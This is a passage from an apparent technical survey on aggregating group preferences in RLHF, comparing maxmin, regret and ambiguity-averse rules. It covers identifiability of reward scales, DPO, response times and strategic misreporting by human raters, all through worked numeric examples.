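A developer could record each group's optimum before comparing candidates and use those figures as benchmarks until the next base model. If the benchmarks are fixed at 100 for A and 20 for B, and a group that beats its benchmark counts as having no regret, adding T doesn't change either regret rule's choice. Relative regret also still selects Q when P is removed, and the filter in the last example would no longer hurt A twice. These figures do go out of date, however. If T becomes possible a month later, B's 10 points still count as half of its optimum, though they are now only a sixth.

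Gulko and Leung show that maxmin, absolute regret and their own rule all subtract an anchor from each group's utility, then choose the policy with the highest minimum. The anchor is zero for maxmin and the group's optimum for regret. If the anchors are fixed numbers, each policy's score depends only on its own utilities, so independence of irrelevant alternatives holds again. But column linearity then fails, as it does for maxmin, unless the developer moves a group's anchor whenever that group's rewards shift. The choice also depends heavily on the anchors. With anchors of 100 for A and 20 for B, absolute regret picks P, but if B's anchor is 60 it picks Q, whether or not anyone builds T.

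## What ratings can and cannot measure about each group

The running example relies on the assumptions that a point is worth the same to both groups and that zero has a definite meaning. Comparisons between responses do not establish either assumption. Two quite different tables of utilities can fit the same ratings equally well, and some rules are more sensitive than others to which table is used.

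### The missing constant

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so no number of comparisons can tell rewards of 6 and 5 from rewards of 1 and 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this result, in which the constant can be different for every prompt. If group $g$'s fitted reward is off by $c_g(x)$ on prompt $x$, its utility from a policy becomes

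$$U'_g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)+c_g(x)\big]=U_g(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_x[c_g(x)].$$

Every policy answers the same prompts, so the errors for each group average to a single number, which raises or lowers every entry in that group's column of the table by the same amount.

The extra 50 points for group B, used earlier to test an axiom, are therefore also a measurement problem. B's comparisons fit the table equally well with or without those points, but adding them changes which policy maxmin chooses and which policy relative regret chooses.

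*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, in practice, developers either set the constant by imposing a normalisation or use only the comparisons and rankings that the reward model implies. One natural normalisation makes each group's scores average zero. In the running example, this means subtracting 57 from A's utilities and 12 from B's, which gives P (43, −10), Q (13, −2), R (−17, 4) and S (−39, 8). Maxmin now picks Q instead of S. Relative regret still picks Q, but B's relative regret there is 1.25, which makes no sense as a fraction because a group cannot lose 125% of what it could have had.

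The problem arises in real maxmin training. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) acknowledge that comparisons identify each group's reward only up to an added constant, which can differ between groups. They assume that every group's reward is a weighted sum of the same known features, and say that this restricts the rewards enough to make comparisons between groups well defined. Mathematically, the assumption can fix the constants, because a response whose features are all zero then has a reward of zero for every group. It fails if one of the features is the same for every response, because that feature acts as a constant. But the features usually come from the last layer of a language model, and nothing in the raters' answers shows that the groups would find a response with all-zero features equally good.

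### The missing unit

The size of the reward gaps is uncertain too, because it depends on how noisily people answer. Suppose group $g$ has a noise level, or temperature, $T_g$:

$$\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_g(x,y_1)-r_g(x,y_2)}{T_g}\right).$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every reward gap between responses. Either change would make a rater who chose the better response 90% of the time choose it only 75% of the time. The standard model sets the temperature to 1 for everybody, so it can't distinguish a group with strong preferences that answers carelessly from a group with weak preferences that answers carefully.

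For example, suppose B's true utilities are 20, 100, 160 and 200, but its raters answer ten times as noisily as A's. A developer who assumes equal noise will estimate B's utilities as 2, 10, 16 and 20, the values in the original table. With the true utilities, maxmin would pick Q instead of S, absolute regret would pick R instead of P, and the equal-weight average would pick S instead of P. Relative regret would pick Q in both cases.

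Noise varies between people. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each rater's answers varied within a theme, compared with a random baseline for the same rater. Most raters were more consistent than chance, but by widely differing amounts, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters whom a developer could remove. This doesn't show that groups differ in noise, but it makes equal noise across groups a questionable assumption.

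Disagreement inside a group has the same effect as noise. Suppose 90% of a group's members choose response 1 over response 2 in 99 cases out of 100, and the other 10% choose response 2 just as often. Response 1 wins 89% of the group's comparisons, and the fitted gap is 2.1, although every member has a gap of 4.6 in one direction or the other. Under absolute regret, a divided group therefore counts for less than a united group whose members care just as much.

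A more basic problem is that how often people prefer one response to another may not show how strongly they prefer it. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and a correct drug dose to a lethal one. If people choose the two improvements equally often, the Bradley–Terry model treats them as equally large. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this objection and adds that most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair, so the model has to estimate the frequencies themselves by generalising from other pairs. It also reports that Bradley–Terry rewards poorly predicted the preference strengths that labellers stated directly.

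Giving each group its own temperature doesn't solve the problem by itself when the reward also depends on the group, because the ratings then determine only the ratio of reward to temperature. The split between them depends on how the developer built the model. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses a model of this kind for groups defined by their values.

### What each rule needs

The economist Amartya Sen developed a way to classify rules by the information they use. An analyst decides which changes to the utility numbers carry no information, then requires the rule to give the same answer before and after any such change. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) distinguishes comparisons of levels, units and zeros. "B is worse off under P than A is under S" compares levels. "A loses more than B gains if the developer switches from P to Q" compares units. "Both groups are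 better off than they would be with a useless model" compares each group with its own zero.

Maxmin requires only that utility levels be comparable across groups. If all utilities are positive, squaring them doesn't change which group has the lowest utility under each policy, or how the policies rank by that lowest utility. Absolute regret, which is a group's optimum minus its utility, requires comparable units. Replacing $U_g$ with $U'_g=aU_g+b_g$, with the same positive $a$ for every group, multiplies every regret by $a$ because each $b_g$ cancels in the subtraction. Relative regret allows a different positive multiplier $a_g$ for each group because $a_g$ cancels in the division, but $b_g$ does not cancel, so each group's utility scale must have a meaningful zero.

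One further rule needs none of the three. It divides a group's regret by the range from its worst option to its best:

$$\min_{\pi\in M}\;\max_g\;\frac{U_g^*-U_g(\pi)}{U_g^*-\min_{\pi'\in M}U_g(\pi')}.$$

Adding a constant to a group's utilities leaves the numerator and denominator unchanged, and a multiplier scales both equally, so the ratio stays the same. In the running example, A's range is 82 and B's is 18. The largest range-normalised regret is 1 for P, 0.56 for Q, 0.73 for R and 1 for S. The rule picks Q because its value is the smallest, and it still picks Q after either change to B's utilities.

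| Rule | What has to be comparable between groups | Original choice | B's utilities plus 50 | B's utilities times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | Units | P | P | S |
| Maxmin utility | Levels | S | Q | Q |
| Absolute regret | Units | P | P | R |
| Relative regret | Nothing, but each group needs a true zero | Q | P | Q |
| Range-normalised regret | Nothing | Q | Q | Q |

*Welfarist Control Design* (2026) recounts work by Kevin Roberts, and by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, on which rules each degree of comparability permits. In the same framework, comparable levels permit maxmin. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) proves that a planner who uses a common unit and otherwise accepts the axioms of the economist Kenneth Arrow must add up utilities. Absolute regret uses a common unit but doesn't add up utilities, so it has to break one of those axioms, and it breaks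 independence of irrelevant alternatives.

If nothing can be compared across people and there are three or more options, the only rules that meet Arrow's conditions make one person a dictator. Arrow proved this for rankings without any measure of strength, and Sen showed that measuring each person's utility gaps does not help if the gaps can't be compared across people. Range-normalised regret avoids a dictator by depending on the menu even more than the other regret rules do.

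In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose among candidate responses with a score that penalizes a response when satisfaction with it varies across users. Adding the same constant to all the satisfaction scores leaves the penalty unchanged, which they consider desirable because reward models are often identified only up to a shift and a change of scale. But adding a different constant to each group's scores changes how far apart the groups are, and so does a change of scale, so the property they prove doesn't cover group rewards that are fitted separately.

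### The price of dividing by the range

Absolute and relative regret change only when a new policy gives some group more than its previous best. Range-normalised regret also changes when a new policy gives some group less than its previous worst. Suppose someone adds a policy that gives A 18 points and B −40, perhaps a model that insults B's members. B's range grows from 18 to 60, so its loss under P falls from the whole range to 0.30 of it. Q's score is 0.37, because of A's loss, so the rule now chooses P instead of Q. B's points fall from 10 to 2 because someone added a policy that nobody would release.

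The rule also treats every group's range as equally important. If B's members hardly cared which of the four models they got, the gap between their worst and best would still count as much as A's. Dividing by a nearly indifferent group's small range also magnifies any error in the fitted rewards.

The rule is closely related to the bargaining solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. In their problem, two parties must agree on an outcome, and each has a fallback if they don't. The solution moves both parties the same fraction of the way from their fallback to the best outcome each could hope for, and makes that fraction as large as possible. If each group's worst option is its fallback and the developer can mix policies, minimising the largest range-normalised regret gives the same solution. In the running example, it uses Q 73% of the time and R 27%, and each group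 gets 53% of the way from its worst option to its best. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the independence condition in John Nash's earlier bargaining solution with monotonicity, which requires, roughly, that if new possibilities improve what one party could get at every level of the other's utility, that party shouldn't end up with less.

Their fallback suggests a repair. A developer could divide each group's regret by the most that group could gain over the reference model, rather than over the worst policy on the menu. Adding an insulting policy would then have no effect. But the repair fails for a group that the reference model already serves about as well as any policy could, because the denominator is then close to zero.

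None of these normalisations is neutral. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* shows that several well-known ways of combining people's utilities differ only in the common unit they use. Two examples are relative utilitarianism, which rescales everyone's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then adds, and Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities. Both pick Q in the running example, but in general they rank policies differently. Ratings can't determine which unit is right.

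### Why regret suits direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation never fits a separate reward model, and regret can do without one too. For a policy $\pi_g^*$ trained with the KL penalty for group $g$ alone, the closed form gives

$$r_g(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_g^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_g(x),\qquad Z_g(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_g(x,y)/\beta}.$$

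The normalising term $Z_g(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real language model. It is also where the missing constant ends up: adding $c$ to the rewards adds $c$ to $\beta\log Z_g(x)$ and leaves the policy unchanged. Chidambaram and colleagues use the fact that regret subtracts one expected reward from another for the same group and the same prompts. The normalising term appears in both and cancels:

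$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_g^*}[r_g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_g]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_g^*}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_g^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_g^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

Take one prompt with two responses that the reference model gives equally often, and let $\beta=1$. Suppose the first group's rewards for the two responses are 1 and 0, and the second group's are 5 and 4. Both groups get a policy that gives the first response 73% of the time. The log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62 for both groups, but $\log Z$ is 0.62 for the first group and 4.62 for the second. If the developer releases a model that always gives the second response, each group's regret is 0.73, and the rewards and the log-ratios both give this figure. Maxmin requires knowing that the first group gets a reward of 0 and the second gets 4, but that information is in $\log Z$, which nobody can compute.

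Relative regret has the same difficulty, because dividing by the group's optimum reintroduces $Z_g$. Dividing by the gain over the reference model avoids this, since that gain is also a difference within one group.

The cancellation removes the constant but leaves the unit undetermined. A group that answers noisily has a policy closer to the reference model, so its log-ratios and regrets are smaller. Using absolute regret in DPO therefore still requires assuming that all groups answer equally noisily.

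### Opposed raters and three-way choices

All of this assumes that the developer knows which group each rater belongs to. Datasets often have no group labels, and many don't record which answers came from the same person. Without labels, the developer has to infer the groups from patterns in the raters' choices, which requires more than one comparison per person.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with a simple case. Let each rater's reward be a weighted sum of features of the response, with weights $v$ for half the population and $-v$ for the other half. On any pair of responses with feature difference $\delta$, the first wins with probability

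$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(v^{\top}\delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-v^{\top}\delta)=\tfrac12.$$

Every comparison comes out 50–50, whatever $v$ is. Halpern and colleagues observe that a population in which everyone is indifferent produces the same data. The difference matters for a worst-case rule, because every policy has zero regret in the indifferent population, while in the divided one any policy that always sides with one half leaves the other half with its worst outcome.

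Ratings sometimes cannot measure even average utility. In the earlier example of a population split 80 to 20, the pooled data implied a reward gap of 1.05, as if everyone mildly preferred response 1, but the true average gap is 1.32.

Asking raters to choose the best of three responses distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one, because a divided population chooses the middle response less often. Suppose the responses have a single feature, with values 1, 0 and −1, and half the raters give it a weight of 2 while the other half give it −2. The middle response then gets 12% of the choices and the other two get 44% each, whereas indifferent raters would choose each response a third of the time.

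The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 econometrics paper by Jeremy Fox and others, states that choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of weights, even with one choice per person. It has several conditions:

- Rewards are linear in known features, and choices follow the many-option version of the Bradley–Terry model.
- The distribution of weights doesn't have extremely heavy tails.
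- The features vary freely over a region that includes zero.
- The prompts and responses that people see don't depend on their tastes.

The last condition fails if raters choose their own topics or write their own prompts. The theorem also assumes unlimited raters and does not establish how many a developer needs in practice.

A small experiment is consistent with the theory. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and collected one choice per user. They then trained a set of models to match the types they inferred. For each of the two opposed personalities, the best model in the set correctly predicted 58% of choices after training on three-way choices, versus 52% and 55% after training on pairs. For the third personality, pairs did slightly better, at 65% versus 63%. Models trained with the true labels and plenty of data reached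 71% to 77%, so three-way choices closed only part of the gap. Some of the gain may also come from the fact that a choice among three carries more information than a choice between two.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two pairwise comparisons from each person determine the whole distribution of preferences across the population, just as three-way choices do. A single comparison is also enough if people report whether their preference is strong. With two comparisons, the developer has to record which answers came from the same person, but the rating task doesn't change. Chidambaram and colleagues also consider repeated comparisons, but they want enough of them to work out each person's weights, and the number needed grows with the size of the reward model. Ge and colleagues need only the distribution, which is all that a worst-case rule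 over groups uses.

Neither result recovers the constant or the unit of the reward. Choices among three options still depend only on differences in reward divided by noise. Ge and colleagues give every voter's vector of weights a length of one, because rankings don't reveal scale. Their model therefore can't distinguish voters who care a great deal from voters who want the same things but barely care. Better questions can reveal which groups exist, but not how much each has at stake.

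### Response times and anchors

People take longer over close decisions, so a rater's response time is a clue to the strength of their preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) builds on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, evidence accumulates at random, with an average drift $v$ equal to the difference in utility, until it reaches a boundary at $b$ or $-b$ and the person chooses. The chance of choosing the first response is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley–Terry model again, so choices alone reveal only the product $bv$.

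Decision times separate how much the difference between two responses matters to a person from how cautious that person is. A person with a drift $v$ of 1 and a boundary $b$ of 1 chooses the better response 88% of the time, and so does a more cautious person with a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2. But the average decision time is $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$, which is 0.76 for the first person and 3.05 for the second. The cautious person takes four times as long to be equally accurate because the difference matters half as much to them.

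Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together recover the population's average preference, even if each anonymous rater answers only once. In simulations, their error kept falling as the data grew, while a method that used only choices converged on a wrong answer. They also tested the method on 98 people choosing between money now and more money later. With 5,000 choices, the estimated direction of the average preference had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, against 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. Both are close to the maximum of 1, so the practical gain was small, and choosing between sums of money is much simpler than comparing two long chatbot answers. Standard preference datasets don't record response times.

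Comparing groups is difficult mainly because the proof assumes one boundary for everybody, which amounts to assuming equal noise. If group B is simply more cautious, the method will wrongly treat its slowness as indifference. A developer with group labels could estimate a separate boundary for each group. Even then, drift is relative to the noise in how people take in the evidence, so a group reading in its second language might seem to care less than it does. Echenique and colleagues also aim at average utility, not at the worst-off group.

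Knowing how strongly raters prefer one response to another gives, at best, a unit for measuring utility. *ResponseRank* (2025), which trains reward models on preference strength, notes that strengths still determine utility only up to a constant. If raters never compare poems with computer code, it adds, the data give no basis for comparing their rewards. Raters in different groups are in a similar position, since no one can compare a response as group A experiences it with the same response as group B experiences it. Response times may therefore help with absolute regret, but not with maxmin or relative regret.

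Those two rules need judgments about a response on its own. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two yes-or-no labels to each response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. In their model, reward follows a normal distribution. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal scores of the two "yes" rates, the standard deviation $s$ and the average reward $r$ are

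$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

With "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 1, a response that 84% of raters call acceptable and 50% call good has an average reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The two labels thus fix both the level and the scale of the reward.

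For maxmin, this works only if both groups mean the same thing by "acceptable". Relative regret requires only that each group know what counts as worthless by its own standards. Fang and colleagues took their labels from other reward models or from scores by judges, usually language models, with thresholds at fixed percentiles. Since the labels didn't come from groups of people, the experiments don't test whether groups use these words the same way.

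### Gaining by misreporting

If the developer's choice depends on how much a group seems to lose, the group's members have a reason to exaggerate. In the running example, with zero held fixed, every worst-case rule lets one group gain by exaggerating while the other answers honestly.

| Rule | Honest choice | Misreport | New choice | Effect on the group that misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin utility | S | A rates Q, R and S at 1 each | P | A rises from 18 to 100 |
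| Absolute regret | P | B multiplies its utilities by 10 | R | B rises from 2 to 16 |
| Relative regret | Q | B rates Q at 4 instead of 10 | R | B rises from 10 to 16 |
| Range-normalised regret | Q | B rates Q at 4 instead of 10 | R | B rises from 10 to 16 |

Raters can exaggerate without stating a number. Someone who would honestly choose a response 60% of the time can choose it 98% of the time, which raises the fitted reward gap from 0.41 to 3.89, almost the tenfold exaggeration in the table. Relative and range-normalised regret don't change if raters exaggerate everything equally, but they can change if raters understate how much they like a compromise.

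*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a labeller gains by answering dishonestly under maxmin training. Two labellers both get a utility of 0.5 from response $a$, while response $b$ gives the first 0.75 and the second 0.375. Maxmin picks $a$ because its lowest utility is higher. If the first labeller answers as though $a$ were worth nothing, the lowest reported utility is 0 for $a$ and 0.375 for $b$, so maxmin picks $b$ and the first labeller gets 0.75. The paper also shows that under another method, which maximises a cautious estimate of average welfare, one dishonest labeller can reduce the true average almost to zero.

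A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any such method will in some cases deliver at most about $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, however much data it has. The proof treats labellers as voters and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule that can elect three or more candidates must always follow one particular voter. Suppose there are ten labellers, and the one the method follows slightly prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$, while the other nine put $a_2$ first and get nothing from $a_1$. Choosing $a_1$ gives the ten an average utility of 0.1, when $a_2$ would have given them nearly 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues' result is about averages, but this case is at least as bad for the worst-off, whose utility is 0 instead of nearly 1.

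With stronger assumptions, a method can be almost strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a reward to each labeller, take the median weight on each feature, and choose the policy that does best under a pessimistic estimate of those medians. If the comparisons cover the possible policies well, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller. Average welfare approaches the best possible as the number of labellers and $n$ both increase.

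The proof requires that a policy can set each feature independently. For example, making a model blunter must never make it less thorough. The proof also treats each labeller as a separate party. In a large pool, one rater has little influence on a group's fitted reward, and raters would have to coordinate to tell the lies in the table. The median also gives a small group no special protection. If 80% of labellers want more of some feature and 20% want less, the policy follows the 80%, no matter how much the other 20% lose.

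## Ambiguity-averse rules between the average and the worst case

In the running example, the equal-weight average picks P and leaves group B with 2 points. Maxmin picks S, which gives B 18 more points than P does and group A 82 fewer. A developer who finds both results hard to defend can use a rule between the two. Economists have proposed several families of such rules since 1951, mostly to describe people who don't know the odds they face. When applied to groups, almost all of these rules favor the worst-served group, by an amount the developer has to set.

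### Widening the weight set

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule scores each policy by its average under the least favourable weights in the weight set. Suppose there are two groups and A's weight can be anywhere from $\ell$ to $1-\ell$. The least favourable weighting then gives $\ell$ to whichever group is better off and $1-\ell$ to the other, so a policy's score is

$$\ell\,\max_g U_g(\pi)+(1-\ell)\,\min_g U_g(\pi).$$

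As the weight set widens, the choice moves through all four policies.

| Range of A's weight | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | **31.4** | 28.0 | 23.2 | 18.6 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 21.6 | **22.0** | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 11.8 | 16.0 | **18.4** | 18.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 16.0 | **18.0** |

With a lower limit of $\ell$, a point for the worse-off group counts $(1-\ell)/\ell$ times as much as a point for the better-off group. This ratio is 2.3 at a lower limit of 0.3, 4 at 0.2 and 9 at 0.1. At $\ell=0.2$, the rule therefore accepts a loss of up to 4 points for A per point gained by B. A loses 3.75 points for each point B gains in the move from P to Q, and 5 in the move from Q to R, so the rule stops at Q. At $\ell=0.1$, the rule stops at R, even though A would lose only 5.5 points for each point B gains in the move to S. S leaves A worse off than B, and the points A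 loses below B's level count nine times as much as those it loses above it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy some standard conditions and two distinctive ones. The first, certainty independence, requires that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it after both are mixed with the same constant option. For groups, a constant option is a policy that serves every group equally well. Suppose an older model handles half of all conversations and gives both groups 20 points. Every policy's score is then half its old value plus 10, so the ranking stays the same. But if the older model is T, which gives A nothing and B 60, the choice under the 0.1-to-0.9 rule moves from R to Q, because an even mix of Q and T gives each group exactly 35. The usual independence axiom would forbid that change. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the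 usual axiom ignores hedging, which here means making up for a group's bad result under one policy with a good result under another.

Their other distinctive condition, uncertainty aversion, is the convexity axiom under a different name. By the theorem, a person's preferences also determine a unique weight set. But the weights are inferred from choices the person is already disposed to make, and a developer who hasn't decided how to treat the groups has no such choices.

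A rule between maxmin and the average requires both comparable levels, as maxmin does, and comparable units, as the average does, because it has to identify the worse-off group and then weigh that group's points against everyone else's. Either adding 50 to B's utilities or multiplying them by 10 moves the 0.1-to-0.9 choice from R to Q, and pairwise ratings can't rule out either change.

### Adding a term for the worst group

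A developer might arrive at the same rule by a more familiar route, by taking the average and adding a term for the worst-off group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, suggest this because training only for the worst group may harm average performance. They write it in terms of training losses; in terms of utilities, with fixed group weights $\mu_g$ and a share $\chi$ for the worst group, it is

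$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_g U_g+\chi\min_g U_g=\min_{\alpha}\sum_g\big[(1-\chi)\mu_g+\chi\alpha_g\big]U_g.$$

The two sides are equal because the lowest utility is the smallest weighted average that any weights $\alpha$ can produce, and the first term doesn't depend on $\alpha$. The right-hand side is the worst case over a set of weightings, each of which keeps a share $1-\chi$ of the original weights and replaces the rest with any weights. Statisticians call this contamination. With two groups and equal original weights, A's weight runs from $(1-\chi)/2$ to $(1+\chi)/2$. The 0.1-to-0.9 rule therefore has $\chi = 0.8$, which puts 20% of the weight on the average and 80% on the worst-off group. R's score of 18.4 is 0.2 × 28 + 0.8 × 16.

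With three or more groups, this rule gives extra weight to the worst-off group and treats the others alike. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) use a more gradual version, the generalised Gini welfare function, in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives larger weights to lower ones. It is also a weight-set rule, because this ordering produces the lowest weighted total possible with a fixed list of weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a policy that gives three groups 10, 30 and 50 scores 24, while one that gives them 10, 20 and 60 scores 23. Under contamination with equal weights, the two policies tie because they have the same average and minimum.

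### Hurwicz's mix of best and worst

The rule that Hurwicz proposed in February 1951 gives a weight $a$ to the best outcome and $1-a$ to the worst:

$$a\,\max_g U_g(\pi)+(1-a)\,\min_g U_g(\pi).$$

With two groups and $a$ no greater than one half, this rule is the same as the weight-set formula, so it picks R when $a=0.1$. With three or more groups, the two differ because this rule ignores every group between the worst-off and the best-off. Utilities of (10, 10, 50) and (10, 50, 50) tie, although the second policy is better for one group and worse for none. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* points out that the conditions behind rules of this type contradict each other if such an improvement must also rank strictly higher.

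Hurwicz's rule can also penalize compromise. At $a=0.25$, the policies (10, 10, 50) and (10, 50, 10) both score 20, but an equal mixture of them scores only 15 because the best-served group gets 30 instead of 50. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) accordingly lists Hurwicz's rule among those that are not uncertainty averse. A person facing unknown states might reasonably give some weight to the best case, but it is much harder to justify giving a policy extra credit for how well it treats its best-served group. The average-plus-worst rule avoids this problem and gives the same results as Hurwicz's rule when there are two groups.

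### Penalties in place of a boundary

The 0.1-to-0.9 rule treats a weight of 0.1 as entirely possible and a weight of 0.09 as impossible. Halpern and Leung object to sharp boundaries of this kind. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace the boundary with a penalty $c(w)$, which is higher for less plausible weights:

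$$\min_{w}\Big[\sum_g w_g U_g(\pi)+c(w)\Big].$$

The penalty is added to the score, so a weighting with a large penalty rarely produces the minimum. If the penalty is zero inside a weight set and infinite outside it, the result is Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If it is infinite for all weightings but one, the result is an ordinary average. Preferences of this general form are called variational.

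The best-known special case comes from the macroeconomists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who wanted decisions that would hold up if their model of the economy was somewhat wrong. Their multiplier preferences start from a best guess $q$ and penalize other weights by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from it:

$$\min_{w}\Big[\sum_g w_g U_g+\theta\sum_g w_g\log\frac{w_g}{q_g}\Big].$$

Strzalecki (2011) explains in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that $\theta$ measures trust in the best guess. A very large $\theta$ gives the average with weights $q$, and a very small one gives maxmin.

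The minimum has a closed form. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight equal to a common constant, since the weights must add up to 1, gives $w_g$ proportional to $q_g e^{-U_g/\theta}$. This resembles the formula for the tuned policy under a KL penalty, except that the minus sign shifts weight toward *low* utilities. Substituting these weights back in makes $U_g+\theta\log(w_g/q_g)$ the same for every group, and that shared value is the policy's score:

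$$-\theta\log\sum_g q_g\,e^{-U_g(\pi)/\theta}.$$

Machine-learning researchers call this a log-sum-exp. With equal weights and $\alpha=-1/\theta$, it becomes $\frac1\alpha\log\big(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha U_g}\big)$. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) uses this aggregator, and *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) later adapted it for training with group weights that change over time.

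In the running example with equal $q$, the log-sum-exp picks S when $\theta$ is below about 4.2, R from there to 25, Q from 25 to 59, and P above 59. This is the same order as with a widening weight set, but the weights now depend on how unequal each policy is. At $\theta=20$, B's weight is 0.77 when the rule scores R and 0.99 when it scores P.

The log-sum-exp's choice of policy depends on the units of utility. With $\alpha=-1$, it picks S from the table as it stands. If the developer divides every utility by 100 so that they run from 0 to 1, the same $\alpha$ picks P. Strzalecki notes that anyone who rescales utility has to rescale $\theta$ by the same factor. Anyone who copies a value of $\alpha$ from one training run to another should therefore check that the rewards are on the same scale. A weight-set rule doesn't have this problem, because a common rescaling changes every policy's score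 in proportion.

This sensitivity comes from weakening certainty independence. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) gives an argument for the weaker version. Someone may prefer an option only because it is less ambiguous. If they mix both options with a large amount of something certain, hardly any ambiguity remains, so they might sensibly reverse their preference. Suppose the new model will handle only a tenth of conversations, and a model that serves both groups equally will handle the rest. At $\theta=20$, the log-sum-exp then switches from R to P, because the inequality between the groups is a tenth as large. The 0.1-to-0.9 rule stays at R, and either response seems defensible for groups.

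The aggregator also has an axiomatic basis in social choice. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* lists six axioms. One is the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours shifting reward from someone better off to someone worse off. Another is translation independence, which requires that adding constants to the rewards not change the ranking. This axiom as printed allows a different constant for each person, but the log-sum-exp satisfies it only when everyone gets the same constant. At $\theta=1$, adding 50 points to B's rewards alone changes the selected option from S to Q. The axioms therefore don't help determine the missing constants in separately fitted group rewards.

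### Separating beliefs from caution

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take a different approach. In their model, a person gives each possible probability distribution a probability of its own. For groups, the developer lists possible weightings, assigns each a probability $\mu(w)$, and chooses the policy with the highest value of

$$\sum_w \mu(w)\,\varphi\Big(\sum_g w_g U_g(\pi)\Big).$$

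The function $\varphi$ represents the developer's attitude to uncertainty about the weights. If $\varphi$ is linear, only the expected weights matter. If it is concave, a policy is penalized when its average varies a lot across weightings.

Suppose A's share of future users is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The average user would get 11.8 or 90.2 points from P, 16 or 64 from Q, and 18.4 or 37.6 from R. With a linear $\varphi$, the rule picks P. With $\varphi(x)=-e^{-x/\theta}$, it picks Q once $\theta$ falls below about 34, and R below about 13. It never picks S. Klibanoff and colleagues show that as ambiguity aversion increases without limit, the model becomes a worst-case rule over the listed weightings, which here is the 0.1-to-0.9 rule.

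If each listed weighting instead gives one group all the weight, the formula becomes a sum of $\varphi(U_g)$ over the groups, and the exponential $\varphi$ gives the log-sum-exp again. Strzalecki proves that the exponential and the straight line are the only curves whose rules can also be written as a worst case with a penalty.

### Answering at random

These choices are all from the four unmixed policies. If the developer can also draw each response at random from two of them, some rules do better by their own measure.

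| Rule | Best mixture | Expected utilities (A, B) | Score of expected utilities | Average score after the draw | Best single policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin utility | 1/13 R, 12/13 S | 19.7, 19.7 | 19.7 | 17.8 | S, 18 |
| Absolute regret | 10/19 P, 9/19 Q | 85.8, 5.8 | 14.2 | 23.7 | P, 18 |
| Relative regret | 2/3 Q, 1/3 R | 60, 12 | 0.40 | 0.53 | Q, 0.50 |

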